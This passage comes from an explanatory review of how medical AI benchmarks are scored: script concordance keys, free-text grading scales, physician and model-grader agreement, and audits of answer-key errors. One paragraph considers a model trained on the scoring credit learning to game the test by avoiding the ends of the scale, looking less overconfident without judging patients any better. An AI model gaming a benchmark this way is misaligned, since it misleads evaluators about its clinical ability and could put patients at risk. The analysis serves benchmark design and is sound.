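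The trick of choosing 0 throughout may also be less of a threat than it first seemed. Lineberry and colleagues reanalysed a test with a panel of only eight. On three other tests, each with at least 15 panel members, an examinee using the trick would have scored between 0.7 and 2.2 standard deviations below the average. That is still too good for someone who hasn't read the questions, and on two of the three tests it would have been enough to pass with a common cut-off of two standard deviations below the mean. But real examinees didn't seem to use the trick. They chose 0 for 21% to 31% of their answers, and the share was much the same for students and practising doctors.

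Test writers can make such tricks less effective by including more questions where the panel favours +2 or −2 and fewer where it favours 0. However, the questions where the panel favours 0 are the ones that test whether somebody can recognize an irrelevant fact, so including fewer of them makes that skill harder to measure.

In *Examining response process validity of script concordance testing*, Wan, Tor and Hudson (2020) had 209 medical students explain each of their answers in writing, then compared the explanations with the panel's. The students' reasoning agreed with the experts' for 99.6% of the answers that earned full credit, and it was faulty for 99.0% of the answers that earned none. This is good evidence that the students weren't getting their marks by luck or by gaming the scale. It doesn't show whether the experts were right, since they also provided the standard for the explanations.

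### Which objections matter for models

Contradictory keys give both students and models credit for answers that may be wrong, which makes good and bad test-takers harder to tell apart. There is no obvious reason why this should favour doctors over models. Relying on a single panel is less of a concern for McCoy and colleagues' benchmark than for most tests, because its ten datasets come from different places and one unusual panel can't determine the overall result.

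The bias towards the middle of the scale matters much more. McCoy and colleagues report that models score below senior doctors and overuse the ends of the scale. Because the scoring rule penalizes the ends, this overuse may largely explain the lower scores. A model that answered +2 to the question about the flight would get 0.17, even though it agreed with seven of the ten doctors that the flight made a clot more likely. It may have misjudged how much the flight matters, or it may just use "much more likely" where a doctor would write "more likely".

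The wording of the scale is ambiguous. In the version that Fournier and colleagues suggest for diagnoses, +1 means "more likely", which describes a change, while +2 means "very likely" and −2 means "very unlikely", which describe how likely the diagnosis is after the new finding. If a disease was already very likely and the finding adds a little support, both +1 and +2 are defensible. Doctors who have practised with the format know what the examiners mean, but a model may take the words literally.

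Researchers could separate these explanations by rescoring the existing answers with the two positive options merged and the two negative ones merged, leaving "less likely", "no change" and "more likely". The model that answered +2 would then get full credit. If models caught up with attending physicians on this scale, their errors would mostly be of degree. If they stayed behind, they would be getting the direction wrong or treating irrelevant facts as significant, which is a more serious fault in a doctor's assistant. The three-point scale is easier to guess (random answers to the flight question would earn 48% instead of 33%), so the doctors' answers should be rescored the same way for comparison. It would also help to publish the score for answering 0 to all 750 questions.

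Gaming the test is a greater risk with models than with students, although nobody has shown that it has happened. A student would have to work out the trick and be willing to use it in an exam. A developer who trained a model on similar questions, using the credit as the reward, would push it towards the panel's most popular answer without intending to cheat. The model might learn to avoid the ends of the scale and so appear less overconfident, without getting any better at judging patients.

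The objection that agreement is not correctness also applies more strongly to models than to students. Students are training to join a profession, so learning to think as its members do is part of the purpose. A patient who asks a model for advice wants the advice to be right, whether or not it matches a panel's view. If a model became better than the panel at interpreting findings, it would lose marks each time it disagreed with them. Scores between 52% and 68% don't suggest that the 2025 models had reached that point, but this scoring rule could understate the ability of a later model.

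For some questions, research can supply an answer that doesn't depend on a panel. Suppose a finding occurs in 60% of patients with a disease and 30% of similar patients without it. The finding doubles the odds of the disease, which raises a probability of 20% to 33%. If most of the panel answered "no change", they were wrong, and a test-taker who calculated correctly would lose credit.

The long flight fits a clot, but how far it should raise suspicion depends on how often patients with pneumonia or heart failure have also just taken one. A test-taker who considers only the named hypothesis will answer +1 because a finding fits it, even when the finding fits the alternatives equally well and the correct answer is 0. The format makes this mistake easy. Models may be making it when they treat every red herring as relevant, but a hurried panel member could make it too. Where studies have measured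 how common a finding is in each group of patients, benchmark builders could score both the model and the panel against those figures.

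## Grading free-text answers against the reference answer

A script concordance test needs no grader because the test-taker picks a number and a program looks up the credit. But when test-takers write out a diagnosis, someone has to decide whether it means the same as the reference answer. Nori and colleagues give the example of endocarditis, an infection of the heart's inner lining and valves. One physician may write "bacterial endocarditis" and another "infective endocarditis due to *Staphylococcus aureus*". A program that compares the two letter by letter finds a mismatch, although both physicians may treat the patient identically.

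Doctors would probably give the same treatment on the first day whether the diagnosis was "bacterial endocarditis" or also named the organism, because the laboratory hasn't yet identified it and they choose antibiotics that cover all the likely ones. Later the choice of drug depends on the organism, so the shorter answer is no longer enough. A grader can reasonably accept that answer as a working diagnosis or reject it for falling short of a final one, so benchmark builders have to tell their graders which to do.

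### Scales for near matches

Many graders use a scale instead of marking answers right or wrong. The Bond score, named after the lead author of a 2012 comparison of diagnostic programs, rates a whole list of diagnoses from 0 to 5. A list gets 5 if it contains the exact diagnosis, 4 if it contains something very close, 3 if it contains a related diagnosis that might have helped, and 2 if it contains a related one that probably wouldn't have helped. A list with nothing close gets 0, and the scale has no 1.

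A model's measured accuracy depends heavily on the pass mark. In Brodeur and colleagues' study, two physicians used the Bond score to grade o1-preview's lists of possible diagnoses for the 143 NEJM cases. The correct diagnosis appeared in 78.3% of the lists. The figure rises to 97.9% if lists with a very close or potentially helpful diagnosis also count.

Two of the cases show how the physicians applied the scale. In Case 26-2022, a woman had lesions in her lungs and liver, and the reference diagnosis was Langerhans-cell histiocytosis (an overgrowth of certain immune cells) of the lung and liver. o1-preview's answer was the same disease in the lungs "with extrapulmonary involvement". The physicians gave it a 5 even though it didn't name the liver, which seems fair, since the vignette had already mentioned the liver lesions.

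In Case 36-2021, the patient had an infection with *Erysipelothrix*, a bacterium that people usually catch from animals or fish. o1-preview listed anthrax first, tularemia second and the correct infection third. The Bond score ignores the order of the list, so this answer again got a perfect 5, even though a doctor who acted on its first suggestion would have pursued anthrax.

SDBench accepts only one final diagnosis and grades it from 1 to 5. The grader compares it with the reference diagnosis on the core disease, its cause, its site in the body, the level of detail and completeness. The last column gives illustrative examples for a patient whose reference diagnosis is *S. aureus* endocarditis.

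| Score | Meaning | Answer that would probably get it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Same as the reference, or correct and more specific | "*Staph. aureus* infection of a heart valve" |
| 4 | Right disease, with a minor detail missing or slightly wrong | "Bacterial endocarditis" |
| 3 | Right general category with a major error, or a correct diagnosis plus an unrelated one | "Fungal endocarditis" |
| 2 | Only a superficial resemblance | "Fever with a heart murmur" |
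| 1 | No meaningful overlap | "Migraine" |

Nori and colleagues count a score of 4 or 5 as correct because they judged that treatment would stay largely the same. Choosing between 3 and 4 is difficult. For example, "bacterial endocarditis" doesn't name the organism, so a grader who considers the organism a minor detail would pass the answer, but one who thinks it would change the treatment would fail it.

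The rubric can also reward vagueness when a test-taker is unsure of the organism. One who guesses "streptococcal endocarditis" and names the wrong bacterium may get a 3, while one who leaves the bacterium out probably gets a 4 and passes. Adding extra diagnoses doesn't help, because an unrelated diagnosis lowers even a correct answer to 3.

Other scales grade the reasoning. R-IDEA scores a doctor's written assessment out of ten, based on the case summary, the differential diagnosis, the explanation of the leading diagnosis and the discussion of alternatives. Its designers meant it for trainees' hospital admission notes. Brodeur and colleagues applied it to the 20 NEJM Healer cases, with one response for each of the four stages. o1-preview got a perfect score on 78 of its 80 responses, compared with 47 for GPT-4. Because o1-preview's scores are almost all perfect, R-IDEA can hardly show whether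 a newer model reasons better. It also measures how well someone documents an argument, so a clearly argued wrong diagnosis can still score well.

Each point in CPC-Bench's clinical reasoning task raises the near-match problem three times, because the diagnosis, the evidence and its direction (for or against) must all match the discussant's. If a model grader identifies each matching part 95% of the time, with independent errors, it identifies only about 86% of full matches (0.95³), so the measured recall and precision are both too low.

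### How well physicians agree

The two physicians who scored o1-preview's NEJM lists gave the same Bond score to 84% of them (kappa 0.66) and settled the rest by discussion. Brodeur and colleagues also had two physicians score lists for the 76 emergency department patients, and the physicians gave the same score to only 496 of 911 lists (54%, kappa 0.51).

This is surprising, because according to the preprint the same two physicians did both jobs and had even set the reference diagnoses for the emergency patients. To set them, each physician had read the complete record, including follow-up visits, and written down a final diagnosis, and the two had then resolved their differences. But emergency patients often have several problems at once, so there is more room to disagree about what counts as "very close". It was also easier to agree on the NEJM lists because most of them deserved a 5.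 Grading seems to be less reliable for ordinary patients than for teaching cases, even when physicians do it.

Graders may also mark a list differently if they know that a machine wrote it. Brodeur and colleagues therefore converted all the emergency department lists, from two physicians and two models, to the same format. A program extracted the diagnoses, a language model spelled out abbreviations such as "PE", and every list was limited to five entries. Another physician compared 100 converted lists with the originals and found one error. The two graders were asked whether a human or a model had written each list. One answered "can't tell" for 84% of the lists and the other for 94%.

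### When 87% agreement gives a kappa of 0.26

The physicians agreed on 87% of o1-preview's test plans, but kappa was only 0.26 because nearly nine in ten plans got the top mark. The real scale had three levels, but a simplified version with two levels and 100 plans shows how this can happen:

| | Second physician: top mark | Second physician: lower mark | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First physician: top mark | 84 | 6 | 90 |
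| First physician: lower mark | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 91 | 9 | 100 |

The physicians agree on 84 + 3 = 87 plans. If they had handed out the same numbers of top and lower marks at random, they would still have agreed on most of them:

chance agreement = 0.90 × 0.91 + 0.10 × 0.09 = 0.828

kappa = (0.87 − 0.828) / (1 − 0.828) ≈ 0.24

If about half the plans had been poor and the physicians had still disagreed on 13, kappa would have been about 0.74.

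The low kappa reflects real disagreement about which plans were bad. Of the 16 plans in the table that at least one physician marked down, both marked down only three. Their scores are good evidence that most of the plans were good, but they don't reliably identify the bad ones. The kappa is also sensitive to a few scores, and would have doubled to 0.49 if the physicians had agreed to mark down three of the 13 disputed plans.

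A high kappa can be just as unreliable. The two physicians who scored 80 responses with R-IDEA agreed on 79, with a kappa of 0.89. Because 78 of the final scores were perfect, that kappa depends on two or three responses.

### Model graders

Physicians are too slow and expensive to grade thousands of answers each time a new model appears, so the larger benchmarks use a model grader. SDBench uses OpenAI's o3, which is given the full case record and a rubric written by physicians. To compare o3's grades with those of physicians, physicians at Microsoft graded 56 diagnoses from the most accurate version of MAI-DxO, one for each case in the hidden test set, and 56 from human participants. Nori and colleagues converted all the scores to pass or fail and found that agreement between o3 and the physicians, measured by kappa, was 0.70 for MAI-DxO's answers and 0.87 for the human ones.

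The physicians and the grader disagreed on only five of the 112 diagnoses, so the difference between the two kappas depends on a few answers. In four of the five, the physicians thought the grader had been too strict. This is reassuring because o3 is also tested on the benchmark, alone and as the model inside MAI-DxO, and might be lenient towards its own style of answer. But 56 answers are too few to rule out a small bias, and the check didn't cover models from other companies.

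Buckley and colleagues tested the CPC-Bench grader, GPT-4.1, on a much larger sample of 1,467 differential diagnoses that three physicians had scored for earlier studies. The grader matched the physicians' verdicts on 86% of them. This figure is not directly comparable to the 84% agreement between the two physicians on the NEJM cases, because those two had to choose the same level on a graded scale, which is harder than agreeing on whether a list contains the diagnosis.

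The paper also reports an F1 score of 89%. F1 measures agreement while ignoring the answers that both sides reject:

F1 = 2 × both accept / (2 × both accept + disagreements)

The grader and the physicians disagreed on 14% of the lists. Combined with an F1 of 89%, this means that both accepted about 57% of the lists and both rejected about 29%, which gives a kappa of roughly 0.7, close to SDBench's lower figure. Accuracy and F1 don't show whether the grader was too strict or too lenient, because they count wrong acceptances and wrong rejections equally.

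The check on test plans is less convincing. GPT-4.1 matched 84% of 112 scores that two physicians had given in an earlier study. In Brodeur and colleagues' study, 87.5% of the plans received the top mark. If a similar share of the 112 scores were top marks, giving every plan the top mark would have matched the physicians about as often as GPT-4.1 did.

### What grader errors do to a score

A test-taker's published score combines the correct answers that the grader accepts with the wrong answers that it accepts by mistake. If *p* is the true share of correct answers, then:

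observed score = sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)

Suppose a grader accepts 90% of correct answers (its sensitivity) and rejects 80% of wrong ones (its specificity). A model that is right 70% of the time would score 0.90 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 69%, close to its true accuracy. A model that is right 50% of the time would score 0.90 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 55%. The 20-point gap between them shrinks to 14 because this grader multiplies every difference in accuracy by 0.90 + 0.80 − 1 = 0.70. Scores are inflated more for weaker models, and one that is right 20% of the time would score 34%.

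When the grader's error rates are known, the formula also works in reverse:

*p* = (observed score − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The CPC-Bench grader may well be about this accurate. If its errors in the validation sample were split evenly between wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, its sensitivity was about 0.89 and its specificity about 0.81. o3's published score of 84% would then mean a true score of about 93%. If all the errors were wrong acceptances, specificity was about 0.68 and o3's true score would be about 76%. These estimates assume that the physicians were always right and that the grader made errors at the same rate on o3's answers as on the older ones. Still, the range from 76% to 93% is much wider than the few points of uncertainty from the number of cases.

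Grading errors that favour one test-taker are worse than errors that affect everyone equally, because they can create a gap where none exists. Suppose two models are each right 60% of the time, and the grader rejects 80% of both models' wrong answers. One model uses textbook names for diseases, and the grader accepts 95% of its correct answers. The other describes diseases in its own words, and the grader accepts only 85%. The first model will score 65% and the second 59%. Nori and colleagues checked their grader separately on MAI-DxO and the physicians, which can reveal this problem when a single overall accuracy figure would not.

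### Does it pay to list everything?

In a letter to *Science*, Allen Li, who writes online as allenlimd, argues that the scales in Brodeur and colleagues' study favour test-takers who write long lists. Accurate grading would not fix this problem. The Bond score gives full credit for the right diagnosis anywhere in the list, and the prompt allowed o1-preview to write a list of any length. The Grey Matters rubrics mostly add points and rarely withhold them for a bad choice. One question, about a patient who is losing weight without trying, offers 19 points across 22 items. A CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis earns one point, as does asking whether the patient can afford food.

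Suppose a rubric has 20 items worth one point each and no penalty for extra recommendations. A careful doctor recommends eight things, all of them on the rubric, and scores 40%. A model recommends 60 things, of which 16 are on the rubric, and scores 80%. If the grader deducted a quarter of a point for each of the model's other 44 recommendations, the model would drop to 25% and the doctor would stay at 40%.

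The objection is weakest for the lists of diagnoses. Brodeur and colleagues printed three cases that o1-preview solved and GPT-4 did not, and o1-preview listed fewer diagnoses in them, seven or eight compared with GPT-4's nine or ten. The three cases were chosen to show o1-preview at its best, but they fit Ríos-Hoyo and colleagues' finding that GPT-3.5 listed more diagnoses than GPT-4 and was right less often.

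The emergency department experiment is a better test because it limited every list to five diagnoses. o1 still did better than both physicians at triage, with an exact or very close diagnosis in 67.1% of its lists. This figure counts a match anywhere in the list, although Li describes it as the share of cases in which o1 put the correct diagnosis first. Longer lists may therefore still have had an advantage, since a physician who wrote down only three diagnoses had fewer chances of a match.

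For test plans, the objection is largely right. Three published examples show how the physicians scored long lists. In one case, the patient's doctors measured the hormone FGF23 and then used a special scan to look for a tumour producing it. o1-preview's plan had 14 items, including both tests, antibodies for coeliac disease and a possible bone biopsy. It got the full two points, although the scale describes a 2 as nearly identical to the real plan.

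In the second case, which Li also uses, the patient had Crohn's disease and the doctors started with a specialized CT scan of the bowel. o1-preview suggested about 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy, plus four specialist consultations. It got one point, presumably because it had left out that scan. In the third case, the decisive test measured ammonia in the blood. o1-preview listed 20 investigations without it and got no points. Listing more tests improves the chance of including the right one and isn't penalized, though it doesn't guarantee a point.

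The objection matters most for the Grey Matters results, where o1-preview's median score was 89% while physicians without AI help scored 34%. Listing can't fully explain the gap, because GPT-4 also readily writes long answers and scored only 42%. But o1-preview may have covered more items just by writing more. Researchers could check this by rescoring only the first ten recommendations in each answer. If o1-preview kept most of its lead, its advice was probably better, but if most of the lead disappeared, Li would be right about these cases.

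Li also argues that o1-preview has little or no advantage on tests of focused judgement, but his two examples don't support this very well. One is the share of "cannot-miss" diagnoses that each test-taker listed at triage, where o1-preview did not score significantly higher than physicians. This measure also favours long lists, because naming more diseases can raise the score but never lower it. If long lists explained o1-preview's success, it should have done especially well here.

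His other example is the landmark cases, which allow only three diagnoses and three next steps. On these cases, o1-preview scored 20 points higher than physicians with conventional resources, but the 95% confidence interval ran from just below zero to 41 points. Six cases are too few to show whether the advantage is large or doesn't exist.

Brodeur and colleagues don't appear to have replied publicly to the letter. They have published their rubrics and analysis code, which should help others test the objection.

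Several methods keep answers from scoring higher just by listing more items, but each has a drawback. CPC-Bench limits its lists to ten diagnoses, which works for a differential but is awkward for a management plan, because some patients need more than ten things done. Counting precision as well as recall penalizes padding, but also penalizes good ideas that the experts didn't mention. The fairest solution is probably to have physicians rate the harmful and useless options as well as the good ones, as Wu and colleagues did for NOHARM, but that takes thousands of ratings.

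### PrIME-LLM and the opposite rule

PrIME-LLM's grading rule means that a single extra diagnosis can make an answer fail. PrIME-LLM comes from *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, April 2026), which tested 21 models on 29 vignettes from the *MSD Manual*, a medical reference work. All 21 models failed at differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time. Mass General Brigham's announcement, *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, reports this failure rate alongside a success rate of more than 90% for the final diagnosis.

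The two figures appear to come from different scoring rules. The manual's questions can have several correct answers, and readers are asked to select all that apply. The models replied in free text, and a medical student matched each reply to the manual's options. Rao and colleagues counted a reply as a failure unless it included every correct option and no incorrect ones. A model that named five of six correct diagnoses failed, and so did one that named all six plus an incorrect one. HealthDay reported that the failure rate for the final diagnosis was below 40% under this rule, whereas the announcement's success rate of more than 90% would suggest a failure rate below 10%. The announcement's figure presumably includes partial credit.

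Peter Attia MD's *Clinical performance of AI models*, a commentary on the study, puts accuracy on differential diagnosis at around 75% when partial credit counts. This allows a comparison under each rule:

| Scoring rule | Final diagnosis | Differential diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with partial credit | Over 90% | About 75% |
| Failure rate without partial credit | Under 40% | Over 80% |

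The models did worse on differential diagnosis under both rules, so the choice of rule alone doesn't explain the weakness. Rao and colleagues used a regression to estimate the difference in accuracy at about 21 percentage points, but comparing a 90% success rate with an 80% failure rate makes it look much larger.

A model can fail more than 80% of questions even if it judges most options correctly. Suppose each question has six options and the model judges each one correctly 75% of the time, independently. It gets all six right 0.75⁶ ≈ 18% of the time, so it fails 82% of the questions. Questions about the final diagnosis probably have fewer correct options, which would make a perfect answer easier.

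Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle on a single answer too early, while clinicians keep several possibilities open. But a model also fails if it keeps too many possibilities open, so the failure rate can't establish this. Counting missing and extra diagnoses separately would show which mistake was more common. Rao and colleagues also left the models' optional reasoning settings off, so the results may understate what the same models could do in normal use. Only one student graded each reply, although different students usually graded a model's three attempts at a vignette.

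Rao and colleagues combined the results into a single score, which they say rewards balanced performance. They plotted each model's accuracy in five areas (differential diagnosis, testing, final diagnosis, management and other questions) on a five-sided chart, then divided the area of the resulting shape by the largest possible area. If the accuracies in order around the chart are *a* to *e*, this works out as:

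PrIME-LLM score = (*ab* + *bc* + *cd* + *de* + *ea*) / 5

If a model has the same accuracy in every area, its PrIME-LLM score is that accuracy squared, so 80% becomes 0.64 and 90% becomes 0.81. Squaring accounts for much of the score's apparent improvement over ordinary accuracy. The models' overall accuracy ranged from 81% to 90% and their PrIME-LLM scores from 0.64 to 0.78, but the two measures ranked them in almost the same order.

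The formula doesn't always give a more balanced model a higher score. A model with 100% in three neighbouring areas on the chart and 50% in the other two gets 0.65, slightly more than a model with 80% in all five, although both average 80%. If the two weak areas aren't next to each other, the first model's score falls to 0.60. The order in which the researchers arranged the five areas can therefore determine which model scores higher.

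## Checking the answer key for errors and disagreement

Even a perfect grader gives the wrong mark when the reference answer is wrong. In *ClinicalBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about hospital records, a physician reviewed 240 answers graded by a keyword-matching program and agreed with the program 54% of the time. Errors in the reference answers caused 63% of the program's wrongful rejections. The physician had also designed the system under test, so the review was not independent, but it suggests that some apparent grading errors are errors in the answer key.

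### Slips, unclear questions and real differences of opinion

A physician who disagrees with an answer key may have found a slip, such as a misread number or a click on the wrong box. The question may also be unclear, so that the physician interpreted it differently from the experts who set the key. Or competent physicians may disagree about the case.

Benchmark builders can correct a factual error in the answer key as soon as somebody notices it if the correct answer doesn't depend on clinical judgement. *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (2025) gives an example from a set of speech pathology questions, where the key named the ninth cranial nerve, instead of the fifth, as the one for chewing.

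Changing the answer key doesn't fix an unclear question, which needs rewriting, or removal if nobody can supply what is missing. Warner and colleagues had a practising physician review samples from several exam benchmarks. One question, from MedQA (a set in the style of the US medical licensing exam), depended on an ECG that the text version left out. Another question, about the angle of a dental blade, gave only the letters "A", "B", "C" and "D" as options.

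When good physicians disagree about a question, the benchmark should keep the distribution of their answers, as a script concordance test does, or exclude the question from any score that accepts only one answer. Otherwise it marks defensible answers wrong.

The causes of disagreement with an answer key can be hard to tell apart. For *FindTheFlaws* (2025), clinicians answered 319 MedQA questions, most of which GPT-4 had got wrong according to the key. Sometimes both clinicians who answered a question disagreed with the key. They might both have been wrong, the key might have been wrong, or they might have followed British practice on a question that assumed American practice.

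Two simple experiments would help distinguish real disagreement between physicians from slips and unclear questions. In the first, the same physician answers again some weeks later without seeing the earlier answer, and will probably correct a slip but repeat a settled opinion. In the second, the benchmark's builders add the missing fact or say which country's guidelines apply. If the physicians then agree, the question was unclear. If they still disagree after both experiments, the disagreement is probably real.

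### How often physicians disagreed in HealthBench

HealthBench's physicians often disagreed about whether a reply met the criteria they had agreed on. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 yes-or-no judgements by 186 physicians on whether a reply met one of 34 criteria. The physicians split on 22.5% of the 29,511 combinations of reply and criterion. Exactly two physicians judged 94% of these combinations, so a split nearly always means one yes and one no.

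The physicians said yes 77% of the time, so they would agree on about 65% of cases by chance. They actually agreed on 77.5%, which gives a kappa of about 0.36.

Borgohain and Mariathas then examined what explained the variation in yes and no judgements. Differences in leniency between physicians explained 2.4% of it, and differences in difficulty between criteria explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% was specific to the case. Leaving out the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points, so choosing graders who are more alike in strictness would barely reduce disagreement.

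The 81.8% is not all disagreement, however. The statistical model had no separate term for the case itself, so the remainder includes real differences between replies that both physicians noticed. The split rate gives a rough idea of how much. When two physicians judge each case, the variance within cases is half the rate at which pairs disagree:

variance within cases ≈ 0.22 / 2 = 0.11

share of the total variance ≈ 0.11 / 0.18 ≈ 61%

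Subtracting the 2.4% for leniency leaves a little under 60% for disagreement about particular cases. The other 20% or so reflects the physicians' ability to tell good replies from bad ones.

Most of the obvious explanations for the disagreement failed. No medical specialty stood out reliably from any other, and a program that had the full text of each case could not predict a split better than a coin toss. The best clue was missing information. In a subset of 8,526 cases, HealthBench's physicians had separately tagged each conversation by the kind of uncertainty it contained:

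| Conversation | Cases | Physicians split |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Surprisingly, genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. This may be because the criteria for such conversations sometimes test only whether the reply acknowledges the uncertainty, and two physicians can agree on that without agreeing on the medicine.

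Rewriting the conversations may be worthwhile even though the tags explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. If clearer conversations brought the 28% disagreement rate down to the level of the rest, this subset would have about 30% fewer splits. That assumes the missing context caused the extra disagreement, but these conversations may also have criteria that are harder to judge, such as whether the reply asked for the right details.

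No physician judged the same case twice, so we can't tell how many of the disagreements were slips. Many could have been. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists examined the same breast biopsies twice. When pathologists diagnosed atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer) the first time, they made the same diagnosis again only 53% of the time.

### What disagreement does to the highest possible score

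Suppose a model grader judges every HealthBench case as well as anyone could, and researchers compare it with the individual physicians. When two physicians agree, the grader can match both. When they split, it matches exactly one of them, whatever it answers:

highest possible agreement ≈ 77.5% + 22.5% / 2 ≈ 89%

A grader could therefore agree with physicians more often than they agree with each other, just by being more consistent than they are.

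HealthBench reports macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". Its grader, GPT-4.1, scored 0.709. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute this score mainly to disagreement among the physicians rather than to a weakness of the model, which seems only partly right. If all the criteria are pooled, the split rate and the 77% share of yes answers imply a macro F1 of about 0.68 for one physician scored against another and about 0.86 for the best possible grader. GPT-4.1 therefore did about as well as a physician but still had room to improve.

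This ceiling applies to graders. A model that writes the replies can score higher, because its replies can be so clearly good that both physicians say yes. On a benchmark with a fixed answer key, though, the ceiling also applies to the test-taker. If the key records one physician's opinion on each question, and a second physician would disagree on 22.5% of them, a test-taker with excellent judgement can expect to score about 89%. A much higher score would suggest that the model had learned the habits of whoever wrote the key. Keeping every physician's answer, as Borgohain and Mariathas recommend, would let researchers see whether a model was wrong or had given a minority answer.

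### The relabelling of MedQA

Google's Med-Gemini team published an early audit of a medical answer key in *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (Saab, Tu and colleagues, 2024). At least three American physicians answered each of MedQA's 1,273 test questions, judged the official answer and reported any missing information. The team then repeatedly drew committees of three from these physicians and counted a question as faulty when all three members agreed that it was. On average, 3.8% of the questions lacked information such as a figure, 2.9% probably had a wrong reference answer, and 0.7% had more than one right answer.

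Excluding these 7.4% of questions raised Med-Gemini's score only from 91.1% to 91.8%. Excluding questions on two votes out of three removed up to 20.9% of them and raised the score to 92.9%. The physicians disagreed about which questions were faulty, so the number of errors found in a key depends partly on how the auditors count votes.

The score rose only slightly because Med-Gemini had already been marked correct on most of the excluded questions. It had missed about 113 of the original 1,273 questions and about 97 of the 1,179 that remained, so it had missed only about 17 of the 94 excluded. On the other 77 or so, it had given the official answer, although the physicians thought the question unanswerable, ambiguous or wrongly keyed. Some of these answers were probably sound, since a reader can often answer a question without its missing figure. But a model that matches a wrong key gains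 an undeserved point, so errors in a key can raise a score as well as lower it. The team could discover this because it had relabelled every question, including the ones its model got right.

### The relabelling of MedCalc-Bench

MedCalc-Bench tests whether a model can read a patient's notes and calculate a standard medical score, such as the Glasgow Coma Scale for level of consciousness. The notes come from published case reports, and the 1,047 test questions cover 55 scores. GPT-4 extracted the values from the notes and simple programs did the arithmetic, so much of the original answer key depended on how accurately an older model read the notes.

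In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) checked the key in three steps. They first had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro examine each reference answer and its derivation five times. The model flagged 279 answers (26.6%) in at least four of the five runs.

Next, five new runs calculated every answer without access to the original. They agreed closely enough to produce a new answer for 887 questions. In 286 cases (27.3% of the full test set), either the new answer differed from the original by more than the benchmark's 5% tolerance, or the new answer was that the score couldn't be calculated from the notes.

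Finally, three physicians divided up 50 of the questions with the largest discrepancies and calculated the scores themselves, in most cases without seeing either answer. Their results agreed with the new answer on 37 questions and with the original on 10. All 50 came from the 286 disputed questions, so the 20% agreement with the original answers doesn't apply to the whole key. If the 50 were typical of the 286, about 230 original answers were wrong, or 22% of the test set.

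Many of the errors were slips. GPT-4 had apparently mistaken a haemoglobin value for albumin, and one program counted part of the Glasgow Coma Scale twice. Other questions were unclear because the notes often covered weeks of a patient's care and the question didn't specify which day's score to calculate. The rules for calculating an answer could also vary. Older American guidance multiplies a daily methadone dose above 60 mg by 12 to get the equivalent dose of morphine, while current guidance multiplies it by 4.7. A daily dose of 80 mg is therefore equivalent to either 960 mg or 376 mg of morphine. Some states apparently still use the older rule.

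Some questions had no answer. One applied a sodium correction meant for high blood sugar to a patient whose blood sugar was low. Ye and colleagues kept such questions and made "unknown" the correct answer, so models get credit for declining to calculate a meaningless number.

Four leading models from early 2026 scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against the original answer key, and 16 to 23 percentage points higher against the new one. Ye and colleagues also trained two copies of a small open model, Qwen3-8B, rewarding one for matching the original answers and the other for matching the new ones. On the 50 questions that physicians had worked out, the copy trained on the new answers scored 51.9% and the other scored 38.4%.

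The new key also has errors. Its answers differed from the physicians' on 13 of the 50 questions. If that rate held for the 236 disputed questions that no physician calculated, about 60 of the 887 new answers, or 7%, would still be wrong. A model that makes the same mistakes as Gemini 2.5 Pro would get credit for them, so part of the 16 to 23 points may come from shared errors. Only one physician answered each of the 50 questions, and that physician could have made a mistake or used values from a different day.

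MedCalc-Bench's developers have released several revised versions. Scores on different versions aren't comparable, and readers often can't tell which version a score comes from.

### Errors that most first readers miss

An audit can only correct errors that somebody notices. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) studied chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infections. Medical professionals, students, AI researchers and GPT-5 marked each section of an answer as accurate or not. Adjudicators then reviewed 834 sections, and in nearly all of them the human annotators had disagreed with one another or with GPT-5. Some adjudicators were medical experts, and others were fact-checkers who had to look for published evidence.

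An individual annotator caught only about a fifth of the errors, as judged by the adjudicators. A majority vote would catch even fewer. If each of three annotators independently catches 20% of errors, at least two of them catch the same error only about 10% of the time, while at least one catches it 49% of the time. Majority voting improves an answer key when each expert is usually right, but it discards correct objections when most annotators miss the error.

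GPT-5 caught 71% of the errors according to the medical experts and 80% according to the fact-checkers. These figures are probably too high, because GPT-5's flags helped determine which sections the adjudicators saw, and errors that nobody flagged were not counted. GPT-5 also missed errors that human annotators found.

An incomplete answer key can make a good checker score badly. When Cecil and Freedman used only the sections on which all the first annotators agreed, the key listed just six errors, and 2% of GPT-5's flags counted as correct. When the key included the adjudicators' decisions, 90% of the flags counted as correct.

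The adjudicators' judgements are also open to doubt. Two medical experts who reviewed the same section agreed 81% of the time, and two fact-checkers agreed 67% of the time. The 81% is hardly better than chance, because the experts found errors in almost everything they reviewed. They might have done the same with sections that nobody had questioned, but the study didn't include a random sample of those. The adjudicators also read comments from whoever had flagged the section, and Cecil and Freedman warn that a persuasive but wrong comment could sway them. But 35% of the medical experts' first judgements, made before they read any comments, already reported a major error, so the comments can't explain all the reported errors. The study also couldn't separate slips from true disagreement.

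The same method turned up missed errors in MedExpert, an older set of chatbot answers about pregnancy and young adults' mental health. GPT-5 flagged sections that the original annotators had passed, and medical experts confirmed errors in 78% of them. Some of these errors were trivial, such as the classification of a cheese, and might not have counted under MedExpert's own rules. Others could have done harm, such as a claim about how much bleeding is normal after amniocentesis.

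### What a check of 50 questions can show

Most benchmark builders check only a small sample. For CPC-Bench, Buckley and colleagues had two physicians review 50 random text questions and 50 random image questions, all written by a model. Both physicians judged one text question invalid. One image question had two correct answers, and two were trivial, for example because they only required counting the arrows in a picture.

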